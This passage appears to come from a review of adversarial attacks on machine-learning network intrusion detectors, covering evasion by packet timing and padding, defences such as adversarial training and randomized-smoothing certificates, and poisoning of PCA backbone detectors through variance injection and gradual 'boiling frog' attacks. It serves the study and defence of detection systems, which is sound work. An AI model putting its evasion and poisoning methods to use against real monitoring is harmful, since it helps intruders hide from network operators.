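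These detectors were far less secure against kinds of attack missing from their training data. Zaro retrained them with one family of attacks left out at a time, such as all port scans, then tested them on unaltered attacks from that family. On average, the random forest caught 76.2% of the unfamiliar attacks, XGBoost 40.2% and the two neural networks about a quarter. An intruder may therefore gain more from choosing a kind of attack absent from the training data than from disguising a familiar one.

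### Sending the packets

The other three studies altered numbers in a table, but Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, sent packets. On a testbed, they replayed twelve recorded attacks, including scans, floods, botnet traffic and encrypted web attacks, against six published detectors that they ran themselves. One was Kitsune, an anomaly detector. The attacker only changed packet timing and added packets. The original packets still arrived with their contents unchanged, so the attack satisfies the rules by construction.

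On average, 96.65% of the malicious flows evaded detection, ranging from about 92% against Kitsune to 99% against the weakest of the other detectors. Randomly changing the timing of the same number of packets got only 11 to 22% through, so most of the effect came from the method rather than from noise alone. Combining random timing with random extra packets got 39 to 53% through, a high rate for an attack that uses no knowledge of the detector.

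To check whether the altered attacks still did harm, Liu and colleagues measured the bandwidth of two floods, which depend on volume, and found it almost unchanged. Such checks matter because an earlier method in the same comparison, which splits and pads packets, produced invalid packet sizes in some scenarios. That method also needs a cooperating machine at the receiving end to reassemble the packets, which someone sending spam to strangers doesn't have.

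Liu and colleagues assume an inline detector that drops whatever it considers malicious, so the attacker can tell from a missing reply that a flow failed. The attacker learns nothing else from the detector, which is far less information than a gradient but more than many real attackers would have. Against one detector, 1,000 such trials were enough to reach about 89% of the attack's final success rate. The result doesn't carry over directly to a NIDS that only alerts analysts, because the attacker wouldn't get this feedback.

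*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) studies an attacker who never queries the detector and needs no sample of normal traffic. The targets are industrial networks whose detectors compute features over fixed time windows, and the attacker can change only the timing of packets. A packet that arrives slightly earlier or later can fall into a neighbouring window, which changes the totals for both windows although the traffic is the same. On two industrial datasets, these changes reduced detection for flows with enough packets to redistribute but had almost no effect on other kinds of attack. A comparison method that queried the detector repeatedly succeeded more often, which suggests that feedback from the detector helps an attacker considerably.

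Real senders must also send each packet before they know what the later ones will look like, a difficulty that a table of finished flows hides. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) measured how much this hinders evasion. It targeted classifiers that censors use to recognise applications from the first 30 packets of an encrypted connection, rather than intrusion detectors. Packets could only be padded or delayed, and a disguised flow counted as a success only if the classifier identified it as one particular permitted application.

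Wu and colleagues found that evasion succeeded for 82.0% of flows on one dataset and 81.8% on another when the attacker could plan with all 30 packets in view. When the attacker had to shape each packet as it came, success fell to 33.2% and 5.6%. Most evasion studies resemble the easier condition because they start from complete flows. Some intruders do know their traffic in advance, such as those using a program to upload a file, but a program that relays a person's typing can't plan ahead. The study also found that evasion was harder when the classifier observed more of the connection or relied less on features that a sender can set directly.

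### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker may change | Packets sent? | Share of attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alatawi | A surrogate only | Flow features, with no traffic rules | No | 87% → 67% (ordinary and altered attacks together) |
| Debicha and colleagues | A substitute trained on similar data | Timing, packet count and size on the sender's side | No | 100% → 14% and 96% → 38% (XGBoost, distributed floods) |
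| Zaro | Up to full knowledge of the model | Timing, packet count and size on the sender's side, each within a limit | No | At least 99.9% → 90.9–99.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether a flow gets through | Timing and extra packets | Yes, on a testbed | 78–89% with random timing changes → 1–8% |

Differences in the features and in the limits on changing them probably explain the gap between Debicha and Zaro. The attacker's knowledge can't, because XGBoost failed badly in Debicha against an outsider who never queried it and held up almost perfectly in Zaro against one who could query its scores as often as necessary. Debicha's detectors had only thirteen features, and the attacker could change eight of them, directly or indirectly. Zaro's had 40 that the attacker couldn't change, and a model with that many fixed features can still recognise an attack after the rest have changed. Zaro also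 limited the size of each change, whereas Debicha mainly required the values to stay valid and consistent.

The threshold also matters, because flagging 1% of benign flows would give most operators more false alarms than they could handle. Zaro's figures therefore probably overstate what an operator with a stricter threshold would achieve. The two studies differ in all of these respects and in their data, so we can't tell from them how much each difference contributes.

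The contrast between Zaro and Liu is more instructive because both included neural networks that read flow statistics. A limit on how far each feature may move doesn't correspond to any limit on what the sender can do. A few extra packets can change a short flow's counts, sizes and gaps all at once, by far more than a factor of two. Liu and colleagues showed the same effect with a defence that guarantees a detector's verdict while the features stay within a certain distance of their original values. The attack kept a high success rate because its extra packets moved the features beyond that distance.

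Feature-space tests can therefore overstate evasion by counting impossible records as successes, or understate it by missing real traffic that lies outside the limits the researchers chose. The theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues doesn't protect against understating it, because it assumes that the limits describe what the attacker can really do.

Holding the server's replies fixed is a similar simplification. It suits a scan or a flood, where the attacker controls only one side of the connection, though even there the replies shift when the sender's packets do. An intruder who sends stolen files to their own machine controls both ends, so the simplification doesn't suit that case. Wu and colleagues assumed this kind of cooperation between the two ends, with a relay beyond the censor that shaped the traffic in the other direction. A detector that relies on the server's half of the record would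 be more reliable against scans than against data theft.

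## Which defences against evasion hold up?

A defender can train the detector on altered attacks, combine several detectors, or add a second model that looks for signs of alteration. A defender can also rely on features that are hard for an attacker to change, or compute a guarantee that small changes can't alter the verdict. Nearly all of these defences do well in the experiments that introduced them, but how much those results mean depends largely on whether the attacker in the experiment knew about the defence.

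### What a score against a fixed attack measures

Suppose an intruder disguises a scan by changing the gaps between packets, and the defender adds a check for unnatural gaps. Researchers generate 10,000 scans disguised this way, and the check catches 9,900. That 99% detection rate applies to only one way of altering traffic. An intruder who learns about the check can leave the gaps alone and pad the packets instead, and the check may then catch almost nothing.

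A defence's robustness is its lowest detection rate across all the methods an attacker could use to alter attacks while keeping them working. Testing against a single method therefore gives only an upper limit on robustness. A defence that catches 10% of the altered attacks in such a test is weak, but one that catches 99% might still do worse against another method.

In an adaptive test, researchers search for the alterations that the defence handles worst. If the defence is a second check, the attacker has to both lower the detector's score and pass the check. The result is still only an upper limit on the defence's robustness, because the researchers may have missed more effective alterations. A failed adaptive attack is good evidence for a defence only if the same attack works when the defence is switched off.

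### Training on altered attacks

In adversarial training, the defender alters known attacks the way an evader would, labels them malicious and adds them to the training data. This pushes the decision boundary outwards in the directions the altered examples cover. Adversarial training helped a great deal in Alatawi's tests, where the same eight methods produced the training and test examples.

Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, tested adversarial training on kinds of change that the training had not covered. They retrained a group of six classifiers, which vote on each flow, on a mixture of half clean data and half data altered by a gradient method. Against five gradient-based attacks, the retrained group averaged 92.0% accuracy and the ordinary group 92.5%. These attacks barely hurt the ordinary group, so retraining had little room to improve accuracy. Two other attacks did not use the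 gradient. One added random noise to every feature, and the other shifted every feature by a small fixed amount. The ordinary group's accuracy was 54.5% against the noise and 49.1% against the shift, and the retrained group's was 53.4% and 48.9%.

The retraining therefore gave no protection against unfamiliar changes, which is where the detector needed it. These changes were also larger than those in the training examples, at about 0.05 standard deviations per feature compared with 0.02, so their size may explain part of the failure. An intruder, however, can use both methods and sizes of change that the defender didn't train on.

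In *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues reported a much larger benefit. In the first layer of their system, seven classifiers feed their predictions to an eighth model. In the second, an autoencoder rechecks the traffic that model passes. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, and if it has trained only on benign traffic, it rebuilds unusual traffic badly. Adding altered attacks to the training data raised the first layer's detection rate from 72.4% to 90.3% on NSL-KDD and from 86.1% to 99.8% on UNSW-NB15, another common benchmark. The autoencoder added another 2.7 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively. It isn't clear how far these gains reflect resistance to evasion, because Soltani and colleagues describe them in one place as results on unmodified traffic and in another as evidence about adversarial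 attacks.

Soltani and colleagues got mixed results when they compared the two-layer system with simpler models. On NSL-KDD, it had a higher F1 score than any single classifier on both altered and unaltered traffic. On UNSW-NB15, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each flow like the training flows most similar to it, did better on unaltered traffic (81.5 against 73.6) and on traffic altered by either of the two attack methods, even though it had no adversarial training. The altered traffic was made with other models as targets, so the study did not test attacks aimed at the two-layer system itself.

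The recheck also causes false alarms. The autoencoder's threshold is the 95th percentile of its errors on validation data. If those data resemble the benign traffic that reaches the autoencoder, it will flag about 5% of that traffic, or some 50,000 flows a day on the million-flow network from the first section.

### Several detectors instead of one

An ensemble combines several models in the hope that a change that fools one won't fool the rest. This fails when the models share weaknesses. In Alatawi's tests, more than half of the altered attacks still got past a vote among ordinary detectors.

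Olukola and Rahimi's system computes a suspicion score for each flow from three signals: how much the six classifiers in its ensemble disagree, how uncertain their combined verdict is, and how far the flow lies from typical benign traffic. It weighs these signals differently depending on whether the flow looks like the product of a gradient attack or of a broader shift. It also changes how much each classifier's vote counts.

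Accuracy across the seven attacks rose from 80.9% for the ordinary ensemble to 84.8%. Most of the gain came from the random-noise attack, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8%. The system did slightly worse than the ordinary ensemble on the gradient attacks, and it did not improve accuracy on UNSW-NB15 (52.7% against 52.9%). Olukola and Rahimi attribute the lack of improvement on UNSW-NB15 to the dataset's 190 features, compared with 77 in their main test. If every feature may change by the same amount, the total distance an attacker can move an input grows with the square root of the number of features, so the attacker could move about 1.57 times as far on UNSW-NB15.

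With the defence, reported accuracy on clean traffic fell from 98.3% to 96.3%. The clean test flows were all benign, so the false-positive rate rose from 1.7% to 3.7%. On the network with a million flows a day, the defence would raise the number of false alarms from 17,000 a day, which was already too many, to about 37,000.

Olukola and Rahimi also ran an adaptive test, which most of the other studies of defences did not. The attacker knew the whole system and tried to lower the suspicion score while keeping the verdict wrong. Of the two versions of the attack they tested, the more successful one worked 4.2% of the time, and neither lowered the suspicion score. Olukola and Rahimi suggest that the attacker may face conflicting requirements from the three signals, but caution that testing two variants does not guarantee robustness.

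A weak search would produce the same result, and the study's figures suggest that the search was weak. The ordinary ensemble, without the new defences, correctly classified 95.8% of the stronger attack's inputs, and the defended system correctly classified 94.4%. An attack that fails against the undefended system can't show that the defence works. The suspicion score flagged only 3.1% of those inputs, and only 2.4% and 1.8% of the inputs from two ordinary gradient attacks, so the classifiers themselves accounted for nearly all of the system's accuracy on these attacks.

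### A second detector for altered inputs

Debicha's filter, which checks each feature for signs of alteration, raised average detection only to between 60% and 74%. In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (July 2026), Bunzel and Siwakoti reported far better results, with scores of at least 0.99 on several measures, for two checks designed against one published attack, PANDA.

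PANDA represents 235 consecutive packets as an image with one row per packet. The first 32 columns encode the time since the previous packet, and the rest encode addresses, port numbers and length. The attacker alters only the timing columns until an autoencoder trained on benign traffic reconstructs the image well enough to classify it as benign.

Bunzel and Siwakoti's first check measures how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls in the timing columns. In camera traffic, that share was about 4% before the traffic was altered and about 32% after. The check raises an alarm at 16%. The second check passes only the timing bits, without the image, through a small autoencoder trained on clean traffic. It flags any run of packets whose timing that autoencoder can't reconstruct.

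The first check wrongly flagged 2 of 39,058 clean windows (runs of 235 packets) and missed 111 of 39,058 altered ones. The second wrongly flagged 1 of 1,342 clean windows and missed 19 of 1,342 altered ones, a detection rate of 98.6%, slightly below the 0.99 in the abstract. The first check did much worse on port scans and service detection for one smart light bulb, catching only 28% and 24% of altered windows. Because it missed only 111 windows in total, those two cases can have included at most about 154 altered windows, too few to lower the overall score much.

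The attacker in this study did not know about either check. Both checks look for changes in timing because PANDA changes timing, and Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker who altered other fields and kept the timing natural might evade both. They tested one attack method at one strength and left adaptive attackers to future work.

The attack also proved fragile. Packet times in a saved capture are whole microseconds and must move forward, and when the researchers saved the altered traffic and read it back, its anomaly score returned almost to that of the original attack. The first check was therefore run on numbers in memory that no network had carried, and the second on saved traffic, most of which would no longer have evaded the original detector. The near-perfect scores show that the checks recognise PANDA's traces, but give little indication of how well they would detect a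 different attack or one that still works on a real network.

### Features that are costly to change

A defender can also build the detector on features that the attacker can't change, or can change only by weakening the attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) sorts flow features by how much control a remote sender has over them. The sender directly sets port numbers, TCP flags (markers that open, close or manage a connection) and the number and size of outgoing packets. The sender can influence but not directly set timing statistics that cover both directions, because these depend on both machines. Li counts the server's replies as beyond the sender's control. By this classification, the sender directly sets 14 of 25 features in one benchmark, 25 of 82 in another and 27 of 83 in a third.

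The evidence that such features make detectors robust is mostly indirect, such as the contrast between Zaro's detectors and Debicha's. Li's classification also assumes that the attacker controls only one end of the connection.

Restricting a detector to features an attacker can't control can also make it miss attacks. In *BARS* (2023), unrelated to the 2026 false-alarm study of the same name, Kai Wang, Zhiliang Wang and colleagues looked for the features in which small changes could most easily alter a classifier's verdict on a web flood. The two most sensitive features were the amount of data the sender offers to accept at the start of a connection and the longest gap between the sender's packets, both of which the sender controls. When the researchers replaced these two features with random values, the classifier's detection rate for the flood fell from 100% to 77%. Because the most informative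 features were also ones an attacker could change, a defender who dropped them would miss many attacks from people who weren't trying to evade detection.

### Certified robustness

The evidence for the defences so far is experimental. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no change within a set size can alter the verdict on a particular input, whatever method the attacker uses. Adaptive tests are therefore unnecessary within that limit.

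The certificates for traffic detectors discussed here build on randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a flow's features, adds random noise to each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common verdict. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) how far such a verdict is safe. If a fraction p of the noisy copies, more than half, receives the winning verdict, then no change shorter than

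R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can overturn it. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each feature.

The proof uses the fact that altering a flow shifts the cloud of its noisy copies without changing the cloud's shape. If the original and shifted clouds overlap heavily, a verdict given to a large majority of copies in one must still be the majority verdict in the other. For a change of length δ, the fraction of copies receiving that verdict can fall from p to no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which reaches one half when δ equals R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from these fractions alone.

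Suppose a detector measures each feature in standard deviations, adds noise with σ = 0.25 to copies of a malicious flow, and judges 90% of the copies to be malicious. The certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. If the attacker shifts two features by 0.2 each, the change has length √(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.28. At least 56% of the copies will still be judged malicious, which is a majority, so the detector is certain to raise an alarm. If the attacker shifts three features by 0.2, the length is 0.35 and the malicious fraction could fall to 46%, so the certificate no longer applies, although the detector may still catch the flow. If the number of packets per flow has a standard deviation of 50, a shift of 0.2 is ten packets.

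The system can't observe p exactly, so it estimates a lower bound from a sample of noisy copies and abstains if that bound is one half or less. Li certified detectors built on large language models, which read a flow's features as text. Each noisy copy requires a run of the model, so Li used only 200 per flow, with a confidence level of 99.9%. Even if all 200 copies get the same label, the bound on p is 0.001^(1/200) = 0.966, so the largest radius any detector can reach at these settings is 0.456 for σ = 0.25.

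More noise allows larger radii but makes flows harder to tell apart, and a detector that never trained on noisy data may classify the noisy copies badly. In Li's tests, models trained only on clean data correctly classified and certified 14% to 57% of flows at a small radius of 0.05. Training on noisy copies raised this to 68% to 100% on two benchmarks. Adding noise only to the features that the sender directly sets also helped, because noise in the other features often made the system abstain. On one benchmark, this scored 4 to 19 points higher than a version trained for noise in every feature.

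Li then calculated the fraction of flows certified to withstand an attacker who changes every directly settable feature by up to 0.05 on the normalised scale. With 14 such features, this requires a certified radius of 0.05 × √14 = 0.19. For the two language models, the certified fraction was 69% and 55% on the first benchmark, 65% and 100% on the second, and 3% to 4% on the third. Training on more noisy copies greatly raised the fraction on the third, but Li measured that improvement at a smaller radius. Accuracy on the first benchmark was about 84% before the noise training, and the smoothed detectors scored 74% to 82%, depending on the model and the amount of noise. The test sets held 120 to 168 flows.

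Wang and colleagues had earlier adapted the method to traffic features such as seconds, bytes and packet counts, which behave differently. Adding the same noise to all of them gives features that tolerate large changes a much smaller guarantee than they could have. Their system learns how much noise each feature can tolerate. The certified region then extends further along the more tolerant features, and each feature has its own radius, which holds if the others stay fixed. The average radius was larger than with uniform noise for all three systems they tested. *Robustness Certification for DNN-Based Network Traffic Classifiers via MARS* (2024) extended this approach to several distance measures.

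Noise training also made one of their classifiers harder to evade directly. For disguised password guessing, it cut the success rate of a gradient attack from 100% to 40%, and that of an attack based on a generative network from 100% to 85%. Another system, which looks for new kinds of traffic, raised fewer false alarms after noise training (1.9%, down from 3.5%) and didn't miss more attacks. So noise training doesn't always reduce accuracy on clean traffic.

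However, certifying traffic as it arrives takes time. Using 10,000 noisy copies of each input and one graphics processor, Wang and colleagues took about 35 seconds to certify 10,000 benign flows for one classifier. At that rate, a million flows would take nearly an hour. For the anomaly detector Kitsune, which scores individual packets, they took about 20 seconds to certify 1,000 packets, so a million would take about five and a half hours.

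They also proposed treating a small radius as a warning sign, because an altered attack often ends just across the decision boundary, where radii are small. With a threshold of 0.15, this test flagged every disguised botnet flow, and 94.6% of its warnings were correct. But the attack was not designed to beat the test. An attacker who knew about it could push the traffic further past the boundary, as Biggio and colleagues recommended for other reasons, although the allowed distance might not always permit this.

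### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate protects a detector's verdict even when that verdict is wrong. If the detector classifies an unfamiliar, undisguised attack as ordinary traffic, smoothing can only certify that error.

The gap is wider for anomaly detectors. Wang and colleagues certify only the inputs that Kitsune classifies as normal, because they consider flagged traffic too far from the boundary to need certification. They therefore guarantee that small disturbances to such inputs won't set off an alarm. This is useful against false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee that a flagged attack will stay flagged after the attacker alters it.

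The distances also suit real traffic poorly. A TCP flag is either 0 or 1, so changing one moves the flow by a full unit, well beyond the largest radius of 0.456 in the example above. Li notes that changes of up to 0.15 can't flip a flag and therefore regards the certificate as conservative at that size, but a sender who can set a flag isn't limited to 0.15. Extra packets cause the same problem, as the attack by Liu and colleagues showed.

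*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines its certificate over the changes an attacker makes to packets. Its noisy copies account for padding, delays and inserted dummy packets together. The researchers tested it on six traffic classifiers and two datasets against three categories of attack that combine such changes. They report much stronger guarantees than *BARS* provides, with very small losses on clean traffic. Certificates of this type match the attacker's real options much better than those based on rows of features, though each still covers changes only up to a maximum size.

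For attacks beyond that size, Yan and colleagues add an anomaly detector. They argue that the attacker is constrained either way, because small changes fall within the certificate and large ones make the traffic look abnormal. They report consistently high rates of successful defence as the attacks grow stronger. In the demonstration that accompanies the paper, however, they generate the altered flows first and then run the same flows against the plain classifier, the certified classifier, the anomaly detector and the combination, so those attackers don't appear to adapt to the combined defence.

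An adaptive attacker can in principle escape the dilemma, because the certificate depends on how far the traffic has moved from the original attack, while the anomaly detector measures how far it is from normal traffic. Traffic altered to mimic normal traffic can therefore fall outside the certificate's range and still look ordinary to the anomaly detector, provided the attack still works after such large changes.

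## How does an attacker's traffic distort a model of normal traffic?

An attacker who can influence a detector's training data can change what it learns so that a later attack looks normal without being disguised. Researchers have documented this most fully for one anomaly detector, which monitors traffic volumes for signs of a flood on a backbone, a network that links cities or countries. The detector's mathematics is simple enough to trace how the attacker's extra traffic leads to a missed flood.

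### Describing a network by a few directions

In *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (2004), Lakhina, Crovella and Diot set out to find sudden jumps in the traffic between any two sites of a backbone. Here, a "route" means all the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another, which networking papers call an origin-destination flow. Many operators can't afford to measure every route, but their routers count the bytes on each link, and a jump on a route affects every link it crosses. Because each link carries many routes at once, a jump that is obvious on its own route may barely show in the link totals.

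Lakhina and colleagues dealt with this by looking at all the links together. On a network with 49 links, the counters produce 49 numbers every ten minutes, which define one point in a 49-dimensional space. The points don't scatter evenly, because traffic on most links rises by day and falls by night, and a single route affects several links. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the principal components. On Sprint's European backbone and on Abilene, a US research network, three or four components captured the vast majority of the variation across more than 40 links. On Sprint's network, the first two followed the daily cycle.

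The detector treats the leading components as a model of normal traffic. It subtracts each link's average from a new measurement and splits the result, y, into two parts:

y = ŷ + ỹ, where ŷ = PPᵀy.

The columns of the matrix P are the normal components, and ŷ is the part of the measurement they can reproduce. The rest, ỹ, is the residual. The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold, which depends on how much the training data vary outside the normal components.

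The detector worked well on clean data. In one week of Sprint traffic it caught all nine of the large jumps that a separate analysis of the routes had found, with one false alarm in 999 normal intervals. On Abilene it caught five of six, with ten false alarms in 1,002 normal intervals. When the researchers added artificial jumps of a similar size to every route in turn, it caught 93% of them on Sprint and 90% on Abilene.

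The detector caught fewer jumps in traffic on busy routes. The normal components point in the directions of greatest variation, so they tend to line up with the routes whose traffic varies most. A jump on such a route falls largely within ŷ, the part of the traffic modeled as normal, and leaves little residual. An attacker can exploit this by making a quiet route's traffic vary as much as a busy one's.

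### How added variance hides a later attack

Suppose a network has two links, A and B, whose traffic rises and falls together, so that when A is 6 units above its average, B is too. The first principal component then points along (1, 1), and the detector uses only this component. Traffic at (6, 6) on a busy afternoon therefore leaves no residual.

A flood along a route that uses only link A adds 6 units of traffic to A and none to B. The component approximates the point (6, 0) as (3, 3), leaving a residual of (3, −3) with a squared length of 18. This exceeds the threshold of 9, so the detector raises an alarm.

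Now suppose that the attacker spent the previous week sending extra traffic of varying volume along the same route. Link A varied much more than B that week, so the first component turned towards A and now points along (3, 1). It reproduces (5.4, 1.8) of the same flood, leaving a residual of (0.6, −1.8). The squared length of the residual is 3.6, which is too small to raise an alarm. The poisoning has raised the size a flood must exceed to trigger an alarm from 4.2 units to 9.5.

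PCA estimates its normal components solely from the covariance of link traffic, which is how the volumes on the links vary together (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2011). The attacker's traffic changes this covariance, and its variation matters more than its amount. A perfectly steady addition would not change the components, because PCA subtracts each link's average first. Variance grows with the square of the size of the swings, so an addition that is small on average can have a large effect if it varies a lot.

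The example keeps the threshold fixed, but in practice poisoning can also raise the threshold, because the system calculates it from the same training data. Any attacker traffic that doesn't fit the normal components adds to the variation outside them.

A large enough disturbance can distort the model without an attacker. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) applied a PCA detector to traffic from Geant, a European research backbone, using measures of how widely addresses and ports were spread instead of volumes. During several outages on 15 November 2005, 75 of the network's 77 input links at one point carried no packets, but the detector raised alarms for fewer than 13% of the links at that moment. The outages had caused so much variation that PCA included them in its model of normal traffic. Ringberg and colleagues recommend removing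 large anomalies before training, but they warn that medium-sized ones might pass through a coarse filter and still distort the model.

### The Abilene experiments

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested deliberate poisoning in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*. They used data from the Abilene network, which then had 12 sites. They counted 54 virtual links, with one in each direction for the 15 connections between sites, and one into and one out of each site. A week of data consisted of 2,016 five-minute averages. The detector kept four principal components.

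The attacker in this study controls one site and wants to send a flood from it along a chosen route. In the week before the flood, while the detector collects its training data, the attacker adds varying amounts of traffic along that route. According to Nelson (2010), who describes the experiments at greater length in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, the attacker can't delay or remove other people's traffic. The attacker also can't falsify the volume reports, because contradictions with neighbouring sites' reports could expose the tampering.

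The detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. An attacker who could see how much traffic was entering the network at the controlled site doubled this false-negative rate by adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the poisoned route. Adding 10% raised the rate to 24%. Attackers who added traffic at random increased it less.

Later accounts of this work give slightly different figures. Nelson reports that the false-negative rate rose from 3.67% to 28% for the same amount of added traffic, and Rubinstein's *Secure Learning and Learning for Security* reports a sevenfold increase. Nelson also tested an attacker who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add traffic anywhere. With 10% more traffic, this attacker raised the false-negative rate to 38%. Nobody has this knowledge in practice, so Nelson treats 38% as an indication of the limits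 of this kind of poisoning.

To measure how much poisoning was needed, Nelson first looked at how each route lined up with the normal components. On clean data, about 99% of the 144 routes were well protected, because every unit of added traffic lengthened the residual by at least one unit. Only the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles were consistently exposed. Poisoning lets an attacker expose a route of their choosing instead of being limited to those two.

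Lowering the threshold doesn't repair the damage. Nelson calculated the trade-off between missed floods and false alarms for every possible threshold, averaged over the 144 routes. The trade-off was much worse with 10% more traffic, and with 20% more, the detector did little better than random guessing. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) adapted an existing, more robust form of PCA to build a detector that held up much better.

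Nelson used real traffic but simulated the floods, placing one on each route in each of the 2,016 intervals of the test week, always with the same volume. Larger floods leave larger residuals, so the same poisoning would hide fewer of them. But Nelson chose the two weeks of data on which the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest floods, so the detector started from its best performance.

### Ten per cent of which traffic?

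The percentages in these experiments are relative to the volume on the links that the poisoned route crosses, not to all the traffic on the network. A route on Abilene crosses 4.5 of the 54 links on average. If all links carried equal volumes, a 10% increase along such a route would raise the total across all links by about 0.8%.

They are not shares of the training points either, because an attacker who sends extra traffic throughout the week can alter a large part of the 2,016 measurements.

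The same added traffic is a much larger change relative to the route's own volume. If a route normally makes up 5% of a link's volume, extra traffic equal to 10% of the link's volume triples the traffic on the route. An operator who monitored each route would have a good chance of noticing this. But monitoring each route takes a lot of resources, and the detector is designed to avoid it by using only link totals.

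### Why adding components didn't help

A defender might keep more than four components so that the model can capture both the ordinary patterns and the attacker's traffic, but Rubinstein and colleagues found that this didn't protect the detector. They don't explain why, but a possible reason is that each added component removes one direction from the residual, so the residual of a given flood can only shrink or stay the same. If the attacker's traffic isn't captured by the first four components, it may dominate the fifth or sixth, and a larger model would then accept it as normal. In the two-link example, a second component would leave no residual at all, and the detector could never raise an alarm. The threshold also falls as the model grows, which helps the defender, so the smaller residual alone doesn't establish why keeping more components failed.

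The number of components is hard to choose even when nobody is attacking. On one set of Geant data, Ringberg and colleagues found that the share of alarms that were false varied between 3.1% and 15.8% as the number of components went from two to six. On another set, it rose from 9.2% with six components to 31.6% with eight. None of the selection methods they tried was reliable. A defender who changed the number to resist poisoning could easily get many more false alarms.

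### Poisoning a little more each week

A sudden increase in traffic is risky for the attacker because the current detector might flag it. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) note in *Integrity Attack Case Study* that the PCA detector assumes its training data contain nothing malicious. An operator can try to make this true by deleting every interval that the current detector flags before training the next one. This works against a crude attacker, but the new model's training data then depend on what the old model flags.

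An attacker can exploit regular retraining by starting small and adding more traffic in each training period. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a boiling frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog won't jump out of water that heats slowly. Consider a simplified detector that flags a link if its traffic is more than 10% above the previous week's. An attacker who raises the traffic by 5% a week never sets off an alarm, because the added traffic also raises the baseline for the following week. After ten weeks the link carries 63% more traffic than at the start, an increase the original model would have flagged immediately.

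The operator can't prohibit gradual growth, because legitimate traffic also grows and the model is retrained to follow it. Gradual change can also go undetected without an attacker. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), a study of anomaly detection in simulated robots, found that detectors never flagged drift below a certain strength.

With PCA, the attacker benefits from changes in the principal components as well as in traffic volume. A small first addition of traffic turns the components slightly towards the route the attacker has chosen. Traffic on that route then leaves a smaller residual, so the attacker can add somewhat more the following week without being detected, which turns the components further.

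Nelson simulated this with a detector that was retrained every week on the previous week's traffic, minus the intervals it had flagged. When average traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, the false-negative rate for floods reached 50% after three weeks. With 15% growth, the rate exceeded 70% in the same time. With 2% growth, it took longer to rise but passed 50% within ten weeks.

The filter did little to stop the slower attacks. At weekly growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, the detector discarded only about 5% of the attacker's traffic throughout. At 15%, it discarded a good deal at first, but enough got through to distort the model, and after about a month the rejection rate had dropped to the same level as for the slower attacks.

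*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* describes gradual poisoning as needing much less added traffic but taking moderately longer. In Nelson's similar comparison, reaching a 50% false-negative rate took an immediate increase of about 18% for poisoning within a single week, but only 5% a week for the gradual attack. However, three increases of 5% compound to nearly 16%, which is close to 18%. The main advantage of going slowly therefore seems to be that each step looks small next to the week before, more than that the attacker sends much less traffic.

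The pace depends on how often the operator retrains. Nelson points out that the same strategy applies to training periods of any length, not only one week. If the operator retrained monthly on the latest month, three steps would take three months. For simpler detectors, which flag whatever lies too far from the centre of their training data, researchers can calculate how far an attacker could shift the model.

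The evidence for gradual poisoning is weaker than for the single-week attack because Nelson generated the traffic artificially. The simulated weeks reproduced Abilene's daily and weekly cycles, random variation and occasional harmless jumps, but had no long-term drift. Nelson argues that such stable traffic is ideal for PCA, so a detector that fails on it would probably also fail on a real network. That is plausible, though the speed of the attack on real traffic could be quite different. Nelson also used simulated traffic because the real Abilene data changed so much over six months that the detector, retrained weekly, often performed poorly even without poisoning. An attacker might not need to poison a detector in that state.

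## How much of the training data must an attacker control?

The Abilene experiments measured the damage from particular amounts of added traffic. They can't establish that any amount is harmless, because another attacker might use the same amount more effectively. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, argue that experiments alone can't guarantee security, because it depends on what an attacker could do rather than on what happens on average. They chose a detector simple enough to analyse exactly and calculated how far an attacker who controls a given share of its training points can shift it.

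### A ball around the average

A centroid detector represents each request or flow as a list of numbers, which is a point in feature space, and keeps a window of n such points. It flags any new point farther than a radius r from their average, the centre c, so the region it treats as normal is a ball around c. PAYL, the detector of unusual byte frequencies that Fogla and colleagues evaded, uses a version of this method.

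The detector that Kloft and Laskov analyse starts from clean data and learns continuously. Each new point it accepts enters the window and moves the centre slightly, while points it flags have no effect. The radius stays fixed, because an attacker could also poison a radius that adapted to the traffic.

The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular malicious point outside the ball, without changing that point. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker can add points but can't alter or delete anyone else's. They also assume that the attacker knows the method and the current centre, since someone who can watch traffic to the same server can approximate both. They measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement

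D = (c_now − c_start) · a / r,

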